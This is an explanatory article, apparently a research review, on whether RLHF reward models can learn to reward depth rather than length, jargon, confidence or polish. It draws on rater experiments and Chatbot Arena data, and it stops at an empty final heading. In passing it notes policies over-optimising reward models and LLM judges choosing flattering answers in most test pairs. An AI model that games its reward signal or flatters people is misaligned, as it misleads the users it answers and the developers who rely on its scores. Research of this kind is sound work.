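# Can reward models learn to prefer depth and insight over superficial plausibility?

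## What does a reward model learn from, and what would it mean for it to prefer depth?

Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to answers that people prefer. They use it mainly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to older fields, including economics, philosophy and optimal control.

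Learning from preferences suits tasks for which nobody can write down a test of success. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether an explanation of inflation is insightful. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes preferences as what developers use when a question has no right answer. He adds that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. If that holds for depth, a reward model might learn from people's choices to recognise deep answers, but it might equally learn to recognise answers that only sound deep. Factual errors are a separate problem, with their own methods of checking. The harder case is judging between two correct answers when one is deeper than the other.

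### From a rater's choice to a score

The pipeline took its standard form in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts (the questions and instructions that users send), and fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons, which are called preference data because they record which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts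 without human raters, while a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward model's score.

A single record contains a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice, but no reason for the choice. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other only mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the first. The InstructGPT contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no items on such matters as made-up facts, ignored instructions and harmful advice. No item covered depth or insight, and in any case the reward model learned only from the comparisons.

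To turn choices into scores, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))`

If A and B have equal rewards, raters prefer each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which every item has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the version above. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

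Training then searches for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the model pays a penalty, the loss:

`loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected))) )`

If the model scores the preferred answer one point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected answer one point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs, which pushes the scores towards the raters' choices.

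The reward gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. If raters pick the deeper of two answers 55 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is about 0.2, however much deeper that answer is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices earns a larger gap than a profound one that few people notice.

Raters also often disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their contract raters agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted those raters' preferences with 72% accuracy and other raters' preferences with 70%. The models predicted a rater's choices almost as well as another rater would, so poor fit can explain little of their failure to reward qualities the raters overlooked.

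A single number also has to represent many qualities. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the rating interface. He also points out that the utility theory behind such scores assumes stable and consistent preferences, whereas people's choices change over time and depend on framing. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

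*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective for the final step as the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the model it started from. The divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have shifted, and a larger β penalises that shift more heavily. OpenAI included such a penalty in 2022 to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Since then, some developers have replaced human raters with AI judges, and many use programs to check results in mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues argue that every variant compresses what people want into a simpler signal, so quite different texts can get the same score.

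### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The term *reward model* covers several designs, which differ in whether any reasoning comes before the score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts current scorers into three families. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. *RRC* (2026) describes this design as a language model that processes the prompt and answer together, then converts its final-layer representation into a score with a linear projection, in effect a weighted sum. A generative reward model writes out reasoning before it gives a score or a choice. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, without special training for the task.

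The types of reward model overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model, and describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a numerical score. Other reward models learn from labels that mark whole solutions or single steps as right or wrong. These are used mainly for reasoning problems with checkable answers.

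Preference data doesn't record whether an answer was chosen for its depth, but an LLM judge can be asked to look for depth directly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this approach. Its standard prompt listed "depth, creativity, and level of detail" among the qualities to consider, but defined none of them. The researchers then took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own items, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and on a question about molecular biology Claude-v1 called the padded answer "fuller and more insightful". GPT-4 made this mistake in only 9% of cases, and today's models are far stronger, so the figures are out of date. The missing definition still matters, because without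 one nobody can tell whether a judge has found depth.

### What depth could mean beyond accuracy

Here are two answers of almost equal length to the old question of why a mirror swaps left and right but not up and down.

| Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|
| A flat mirror obeys the law of reflection: each ray of light leaves the surface at the angle at which it arrived. The reflected rays form a virtual image, which appears as far behind the glass as the object stands in front of it. Optics textbooks call the reversal in such an image lateral inversion. | A mirror swaps neither. It reverses front and back: face north towards one and your image faces south, while your right hand stays on the east side and your head stays on top. The swap comes from us. We compare the image with ourselves after turning round to face south, and turning round exchanges left and right. |

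Both answers are correct. Answer A has superficial plausibility, the qualities that make a text seem good on a quick reading, such as length, fluency, confidence and technical vocabulary. But the law of reflection applies equally to up and down and to left and right, so it cannot explain the difference the question asks about, and the closing term only names the effect. Answer B addresses that difference. Depth here means how far a text addresses what the answer to its question depends on, in a way that holds up under careful examination.

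Philosophers of science have tried to define depth more exactly. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start from the idea that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, and so lets us say what would have happened had things been different. A formula relating a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives does this to some extent, but it fails if someone gives the plant all the season's water on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would hold under more such changes, so Hitchcock and Woodward call it deeper. Similarly, Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height near the Earth's surface, while Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius and so also cover a fall on Mars.

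Their account concerns causal explanation in science, and the mirror question is partly geometric, but the test carries over well enough. If the mirror lay on the floor, the image would be upside down. Answer B suggests this, since a mirror reverses the direction perpendicular to its surface, though a patient reader could also work it out from the second sentence of Answer A. If we compared the image with ourselves after a half-somersault instead of a turn, the mirror would seem to swap up and down, and Answer A doesn't help us predict that.

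An explanation can cover more ground without being deeper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The combined statement applies to more things than either law alone, but we learn nothing more from it about what the pressure of a gas depends on. Many long answers grow in the same way, by adding true statements about neighbouring subjects.

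Strevens (2011), summarizing his 2008 book *Depth*, argues that a good explanation keeps only the causes that make a difference to whether something happens and omits those that affect only how it happens. For example, the textbook explanation of Boyle's law rightly ignores collisions between gas molecules, because the law would hold with or without them. He also observes that people call an explanation deep either because it reaches down towards the physical detail or because it is strikingly general.

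Those two senses can conflict, and philosophers disagree about which should take priority. Some who write about mechanisms hold that more relevant detail always improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober thinks that low-level detail can at worst explain too much. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that depth is one-dimensional and accept that it can compete with accuracy. Their example is older institutional economics, which describes particular firms accurately but explains little. Modern theories of industry explain more but fit the particular firm less well. Two careful experts could therefore rank the same pair of answers differently without either being wrong, but a reward model that returns one number has to build in some trade-off.

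### Insight and novelty

Insight is a narrower notion, meaning a non-obvious point that changes how a problem is understood. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people solving puzzles. Vitello and Salvi (2023), in *Gestalt’s Perspective on Insight*, describe Wolfgang Köhler's observation of a chimpanzee that could not reach some bananas until it saw that it could stack and climb the crates in its cage. The Gestalt psychologists called this restructuring, in which the solver sees the same elements of the problem in a new arrangement. Stellan Ohlsson's later theory, which *Intuition and Insight* summarises, adds an explanation of why people get stuck. Prior knowledge leads them to impose constraints that the problem does not contain, and they reach an impasse until restructuring lifts the constraint. Many readers get stuck on the mirror question in this way, looking for something in the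 glass that treats left and right specially until Answer B removes that assumption.

Extending the idea from solvers to readers takes a small leap. Among solvers, solutions that arrive with an "Aha!" are more often correct than those reached step by step. Yet Vitello and Salvi also report that false insights feel the same as true ones, and that the solver's pupils widen just before the moment of insight whether or not the solution is right. A rater's feeling of insight is therefore some evidence of real insight but doesn't guarantee it.

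An idea is novel if it doesn't appear in earlier work, and unusual wording doesn't make it so. Novelty depends on what others have written, whereas insight depends on what the reader already understood. Answer B may change how a newcomer sees mirrors, but it contains no new ideas. Newton's explanation of the tides is still deep, though it is more than three centuries old, while a table of new measurements can be entirely novel and explain nothing. Given time, raters who know the subject might be able to judge depth from the answer alone, but to judge novelty they would also have to know the literature.

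### Two conditions

A reward model can learn to prefer depth from raters' labels only if raters choose the deeper answer more often than chance, at least when the two answers are otherwise alike. If a hurried rater picks the shallower answer for its vocabulary, the loss penalises the model for preferring the deeper one. This is a practical concern because there is evidence that length and confidence sway raters.

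The model must then use the information in preference to easier cues. If the deeper answers in the training data also tend to be longer, a scorer that mostly counts words can lower the loss almost as far as one that follows the argument, and developers can't tell from the loss alone which one they have built. To find out, they need pairs in which the easy cues don't favor the deeper answer, as in the two answers about the mirror.

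## Do human raters reward depth, or length, fluency and confidence?

People usually rate a real explanation above an empty one, so the choices that reward models learn from carry some information about depth. But they also give higher ratings to text that is longer, more confident or more scientific in tone, even when those qualities add nothing. Much of the evidence comes from psychology and education, where researchers were studying what impresses readers and listeners long before reward models existed.

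### Longer answers are often better answers

If raters tend to choose the longer of two answers, they may simply be impressed by its length, or they may have noticed that it contains more. The length of referees' reports on scientific papers is ambiguous in the same way. *On the peer review reports* (2023) analyzed 85,093 records from Publons, a service that logs peer reviews, and found that papers with longer reports tended to receive more citations. The study attributes this to referees who write long reports asking for more changes, which improves the paper, but a paper that interests people might also attract both long reports and citations. Under either explanation, an editor may be right to prefer long reports.

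Preference data are just as hard to interpret. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether the raters liked lists and jargon or whether the better answers happened to contain them.

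To find out what raters reward, researchers need to change the surface of a text while leaving its substance alone. They can pad a text with repetition and show each version to randomly chosen readers. They can also write a good and a bad explanation, each with and without irrelevant ornament, and compare how much readers respond to the ornament and to the substance. If they only have records of past choices, they can estimate what raters would have chosen if the answers had been equally long, but the estimate depends on assumptions about the other differences between the answers.

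### What padding adds by itself

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomised trial of padding at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They took one referee's report on each of ten papers and lengthened it by hand. They turned section headings into introductory sentences, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the referee's multiple-choice answers, and pasted in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words.

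The trial had 458 evaluators, who had refereed other papers at the conference or supervised the refereeing. The researchers matched each evaluator to a paper close to the evaluator's own work and assigned them one report on it, in a version chosen at random. The evaluators had not seen the reports before and did not know that the experiment was about length.

On a seven-point scale of quality, the padded reports averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If we pick at random one reader of each version of the same report, the padded version has the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices in that proportion would give the padded version a reward about 0.58 higher. However, nobody in this trial saw both versions side by side, and raters who did might notice the repetition.

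The evaluators also rated their agreement with four statements about the report on a five-point scale. Padding had its largest effect, 0.83 points, on ratings of whether the report covered everything it should. It raised ratings of constructiveness by 0.37 and of how well the referee's judgements were supported by 0.31. The statement closest to depth was that the report demonstrated an adequate understanding of the paper. Padding raised agreement with it by 0.25, which was only just statistically significant. Evaluators may have taken the pasted-in abstract as evidence of the referee's understanding, though pasting it in cannot improve that understanding.

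Evaluators in this field also respond to substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers sent referees a made-up manuscript with known flaws, then asked editors to rate the reviews. Editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews by referees who had found more flaws.

### Real explanations against restatements

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested how people's judgments of explanations in psychology depend on the quality of the explanation and on irrelevant detail. One example was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves, which just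 repeats the finding. The researchers then added the same remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe to both explanations, though it explained nothing further.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results from 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The brain remarks made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained such remarks.

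The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so length might have caused the effect. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested this with long and short versions of every explanation, both with and without neuroscience. Participants, 204 university students and 177 paid online workers, rated explanations of four phenomena from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

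| What varied | Average rating with it | Average rating without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real explanation instead of a restatement | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Extra length | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Substance mattered about three times as much as either length or neuroscience. But the effects of length and neuroscience were independent, so a bad explanation could benefit from both. Their combined effect is 0.45, which would offset more than half of the penalty for merely restating what was to be explained.

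The next experiment in the series is closer to how developers collect preference data. About 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one or said that the two were equal. They chose the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain and in 72.0% when both did. When only the bad one did, this fell to 51.7%. One participant called an explanation "more in depth" because it talked about parts of the brain. Even then, the good explanation won more often than the bad one, since the remaining 48.3% included ties. Training a reward model on such choices would still weakly favor good explanations.

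In a third experiment, plain mentions of "brain scans" worked as well as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", so the effect did not require jargon. Participants seem to have valued the reference to the brain itself, perhaps because they took it for a more fundamental level of explanation. Strevens observed that one thing people mean by a deep explanation is that it gets closer to the physical detail. A remark about the frontal lobe seems deep in this sense, even if it doesn't connect the detail to the question.

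Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild but highly significant influence on laypeople's ratings. In their own preregistered online study, 430 people gave 1,624 ratings, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among less expert readers. The researchers were more struck by how little the quality of the explanation mattered, with good explanations averaging 0.89 and restatements 0.20 on the scale from −3 to +3. Ratings varied about as much between the psychological phenomena being explained as between good and bad explanations.

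Raters in these experiments also had an easier task than judging depth. The bad explanations had no explanatory content, so raters only had to notice whether a text explained anything. One of the four items that Weisberg and colleagues used in 2015 was about how people imagine objects, and its good and bad versions differed by a few words. The good version said that seeing and imagining use the same process, and the bad version said that they result in the same array of responses. About twice as many participants called these two equal as did so for the other items, and several wrote that both versions said the same thing. Only the good version gives a reason for the responses, but a hurried reader can easily miss that difference. Two correct answers of unequal depth will often differ in this way.

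Readers have other habits that favour the shallower answer. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists earlier findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, name more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon. Answer A in the mirror example ended with such a label, "lateral inversion".

### An impressive manner with nothing behind it

The best-known demonstration of this kind is a lecture from 1973. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes how Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor and introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured charmingly on game theory in medical education, from a script with contradictions and irrelevant references written into it. Three groups evaluated the lecture, and each gave more favourable than unfavourable responses. No one recognised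 it as nonsense. According to Walker, more than 90% said it had stimulated their thinking.

The original study had no sensible lecture for comparison and no question about whether the audience had learned anything. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) used the original video with several samples of students and added that question. The students enjoyed the lecture and again rated it favourably, but they did not believe that they had learned from it. When preference data is collected, a rater who only has to say which answer is better may likewise report enjoyment, even if a more specific question would have produced a more critical judgement.

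Follow-up experiments varied content and delivery separately. Knight reports that in a 1976 study by Williams and Ware, students who heard a flat delivery were less satisfied when the lecture covered little. When the delivery was expressive, students' ratings did not reflect how much the lecture covered or how much they had learned. In another experiment, 207 students each watched one of six lectures and then took a test. According to the abstract, reprinted by ncbi rofl in *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, those who saw the expressive lectures also did better on the test. The expressive delivery seems to have helped them learn, so their liking for it was not entirely a bias.

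Written text can create the same impression. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 280 students to rate the profundity of sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", which a computer had assembled at random from grand-sounding words. The average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). About 27% of the students gave the sentences an average rating above 3 (fairly profound).

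The instructions probably encouraged some of this. They told participants that the researchers wanted to know how people "experience the profound", and the scale had no option for a sentence that meant nothing. A later experiment is more informative because it added comparisons. Its 114 participants gave an average rating of 2.72 to a mixture of random sentences and vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra. They gave 3.05 to popular quotations, such as one about a river cutting through rock by persistence, and 1.44 to plain truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". They rated the quotations only a third of a point above the nonsense, and rated both far above the plain truths.

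An isolated sentence gives a reader little to check, so these results may overstate the effect for full answers to questions people care about. Authority can make empty statements more credible, though. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (2022), 10,195 people in 24 countries judged meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru, and gave more credit to the scientist. Raters of chatbot answers usually don't see an author's name, but an answer can sound as if a scientist wrote it.

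### Confidence, ease and jargon in AI answers

Experiments with machine-written text have found similar tendencies. In the standard early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or as if unsure, and either in complex technical language or in words suitable for a child. The models summarised news articles, described products and wrote practical instructions. One group of online workers rated the quality of each answer, a separate group marked its errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex it was. The study covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations.

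Answers that seemed more assertive received higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), as did more complex answers (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good.

The researchers therefore checked the errors themselves, annotating 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in unsure answers than in baseline answers, although the researchers found fewer. A confident tone seems to have made the workers less wary. Complex language did not have this effect on their judgements of accuracy, and the researchers found that the complex answers did contain fewer factual errors. The models are long out of date, but the result is about how people judge answers.

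If developers asked raters to score depth separately, the scores could still reflect the raters' general impression of the answer. In some pairs, one answer had been written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor opinion of the answer affected how they judged its facts. General impressions may also have influenced ratings in the peer-review trial, where padding improved scores for understanding.

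Readers may prefer one poem to another because it is easier to understand. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked 696 people to rate poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The participants, most of whom did not read poetry regularly, rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of difficulty, which would require comparing easier and harder versions of the same poem.

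Researchers can make such versions of ordinary answers, and raters then look better than the earlier studies suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They then had the model rewrite each result back into a plain answer, so that both answers in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. On average, answers with more of the feature were slightly less likely to be chosen, with a correlation of −0.12.

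Much of people's attraction to polish in natural data may therefore come from the qualities that usually accompany it. Lists were an exception, since people still chose them in a clear majority of pairs. There are also two reasons to be cautious about the average. One of the researchers' examples replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis", and jargon that heavy may put off readers who would be impressed by a milder version. Vagueness, meanwhile, is hardly a surface feature, because a vague answer has lost some of its content and raters who reject it are rewarding substance.

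### Correcting votes for style

Millions of people also judge AI answers outside experiments. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena, the company that runs it, ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving one strength to each model instead of one reward to each answer. In August 2024 it introduced style control, which adds the visible differences between the two answers to the same formula:

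`P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))`

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each d is a difference between the answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and each w is the weight that voters seem to give it. The first version included length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates all the strengths and weights together from every recorded vote. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. If a model wins mostly in the conversations where it writes more, the regression attributes part of its success to length.

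*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (LMArena, now Arena, 2025) estimates how much the style of an answer affects people's votes. Arena divides the difference between two answers by their combined total, then rescales it so that one unit is a typical difference (a standard deviation). Length has a weight of 0.2381, which means that between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one unit longer would win about 56% of votes. The other weights are much smaller: 0.0290 for headers, 0.0201 for lists, 0.0135 for bold text, −0.0039 for emoji, 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0428 for a negative one.

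For example, if one model beats another in 60% of votes and its answers are one unit longer, the 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in the formula. Length accounts for 0.24 of that gap. The remaining 0.17 means that the model would win 54% of votes at equal length. Even small weights can change a ranking in which many models are close together. When LMArena added tone and emoji to the controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

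Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that uses the same approach to adjust for length, formatting and loading time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies it to a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other features, then estimates what they would be if the lengths were equal. This raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that Chatbot Arena's human voters were less swayed by length than the automatic judge was.

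Citations can also work as a surface feature. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with web-searching chatbots and about 12,000 votes. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Users would have to open and read those pages to notice the problem.

Style control cannot establish that the weight on length is a bias. If a model writes three lines when it can offer little useful information and a full page when it can offer a lot, voters who care only about substance will choose the page. The regression will attribute part of their choice to length, and style control will then penalise the model for length that came from useful information. Arena describes its analysis of tone as observational and warns that a positive tone may accompany better answers. If the best answers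 to some questions are short, the regression will instead underestimate how much voters like length for its own sake. Goldberg and colleagues avoided both problems by padding referees' reports without improving them, though their experiment covered far fewer texts than Chatbot Arena does.

### What expertise, attention and incentives change

Expertise helps most against details that the expert can recognise as irrelevant. A neuroscientist knows that naming the frontal lobe does not explain why people misjudge what others know, and the experts in the 2008 study marked explanations down for it. The evaluators at NeurIPS were also experts, but they still gave padded reports higher scores. Padding raised scores by 0.39 points among evaluators who normally supervised referees and by 0.58 among referees, but the trial included only 124 supervisors, so the difference could easily be chance. Anyone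 reading closely can notice a repeated summary without knowing machine learning, but people may not read every report that closely.

The evidence is less clear on whether experts are better at recognising a good explanation. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, the neuroscience experts were not fooled by remarks about the brain, and rated restatements lower when they contained such remarks. But they did not distinguish good explanations from restatements significantly better than other participants, and some with years in academia gave the restatements two or three points out of three. Only 84 of the 430 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Väth and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues in which experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66,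 a gap about three times as large as the one in the Väth study.

Attention may matter as much as knowledge. From 2008 to 2022, Väth's co-author Julia Fischer gave biology and biochemistry students the "curse of knowledge" explanations during a lecture on good scientific practice. On a scale from −2 to +2, the 887 students in the analysis rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, so adding neuroscience made the explanation less convincing to them. A class on scientific practice may have made them more critical, but the researchers had no comparison group outside it and used only one item. The pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings, and results from small classes sometimes differed quite a bit. A developer who tests raters on a few dozen examples could easily misjudge what they reward.

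Pennycook and colleagues found that students who did better on problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer rated the random sentences as less profound, with a correlation of −0.33. There is weaker evidence that such people are better at telling nonsense from meaningful quotations. The correlation was 0.23 in one experiment and 0.10, which was not statistically significant, in a larger one. Careful thinkers may partly just be harder to impress. That would do little to improve preference data, because a rater who gives every answer a lower score still has to choose between them.

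None of these experiments gave some raters more time than others, so they don't show whether more time would improve raters' judgments. Many of the participants had little reason to spend long on the task. The online workers in the 2015 explanation study, for example, earned 20 cents for judging four explanations. Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators look for ways to make the task easier, and so judge by fluency before anything that takes effort to check. If that is right, paying raters to spend longer on each answer should help, at least with differences that a careful reader can see.

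A personal stake in the answer can bias ratings more than padding does. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points lower when the reviews recommended rejection rather than acceptance, after controls for length and quality. That gap is two and a half times the effect of padding in their trial. Hired raters seldom have such a stake, but chatbot users do when they ask about their own opinions or work. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering answer in controlled pairs only about half the time, but a program had written the opinions in those prompts, so the flattery wasn't aimed at the raters.

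## What does a reward model pick up from such preferences?

A reward model learns whatever predicts its raters' choices. Surface features such as length often predict those choices better than depth does and are easier to detect. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut if it predicts the preferred answer in the training data but doesn't make that answer better.

### A worked example

Suppose that in every pair one answer is deeper and one is longer, and that a rater's log-odds of choosing an answer are the sum of a depth term (0.4 if it is deeper, −0.4 if shallower) and a length term (1.0 if it is longer, −1.0 if shorter). Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, and in the Bradley–Terry formula they equal the answer's reward minus the other answer's reward.

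A deep, long answer then beats a shallow, short one 80% of the time, because 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. A deep, short answer beats a shallow, long one only 35% of the time, because 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. These raters value depth, and would choose the deeper of two equally long answers 60% of the time. More choices from the same raters would only make the estimates of 0.4 and 1.0 more precise. A reward model that copied these raters perfectly would still score the short, deep answer below the long, shallow one.

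Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. If the deeper answer is also the longer one in 90% of the test pairs, accuracy reveals very little:

| Scorer | Accuracy on the raters' choices | Choice when the deeper answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the raters | 79% | Always the shallow one |
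| Counts words only | 79% | Always the shallow one |
| Judges depth only | 76% | Always the deep one |

The word counter and the perfect copy rank every pair the same way, because length outweighs depth whenever the two conflict. The scorer that always recognises the deeper answer has the lowest accuracy. The first two also have nearly the same training loss, averaging 0.519 for a word counter with the best-fitting weight and 0.513 if it also learns to recognise depth. If the deeper answer were always the longer one, the data would determine only the total weight of 1.4, and any split between depth and length would fit equally well.

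### What more data can change

A reward model may also rely on length more than its raters do, because it learns the easy cue first. More data can correct this. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users vote on answers. Early in training, the models predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. As the data grew, accuracy stayed about the same where voters preferred the longer answer and rose slowly where they preferred the shorter one.

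Throughout training, the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did, which Wang, Lin and colleagues take as a sign of over-reliance on length. Even a perfect model of the voters would show some of this gap. In the worked example, raters choose the longer answer 79% of the time, but a perfect model of them chooses it every time. Still, the correlation tended to fall with more data and larger models, so the models were increasingly using other features.

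More data steadily lowered the loss on tests that contained planted factual errors or polished answers that missed the question. On tests of people's or GPT-4's overall preferences, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The researchers suspect style explains this, because their models became less sensitive to it during training, while Chatbot Arena's voters and GPT-4 rewarded it. Correcting for style made little difference on a third set of labels, produced by trained annotators under strict quality control. A model trained on even 15 million pairs from one community may therefore learn little about what another group of raters prefers.

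### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the controlled pairs described earlier to compare reward models with people. Both answers in each pair were rewrites, so side effects of rewriting, such as smoother phrasing or a lost detail, should appear in both and not be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data, went against the majority of human judges in 39.4% of pairs. The correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

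Reward models chose the answer formatted as a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so their choices differed in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed in more than half of pairs. Reward models and people each chose the flattering answer roughly half the time, whereas three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in about 75 to 85% of pairs.

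Of these features, vagueness is the closest to a lack of depth. The researchers define it as making many broad claims about several aspects of a question instead of a few specific ones. A reward model that prefers vague answers rewards text that covers more without explaining more, like a conjunction of Galileo's law and Boyle's law.

The reward models probably picked up their preference for jargon from the training data, where the raters' 54.4% preference for it corresponds to log-odds of only 0.18. A model that had learned this 0.18 reward gap exactly would still choose the jargon every time two answers were otherwise equal. The reward models' percentages therefore measure how consistently they favour a feature, not how strongly. The models still disagree with people, who showed much less preference for jargon when they saw the same pairs.

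### What reward models memorise

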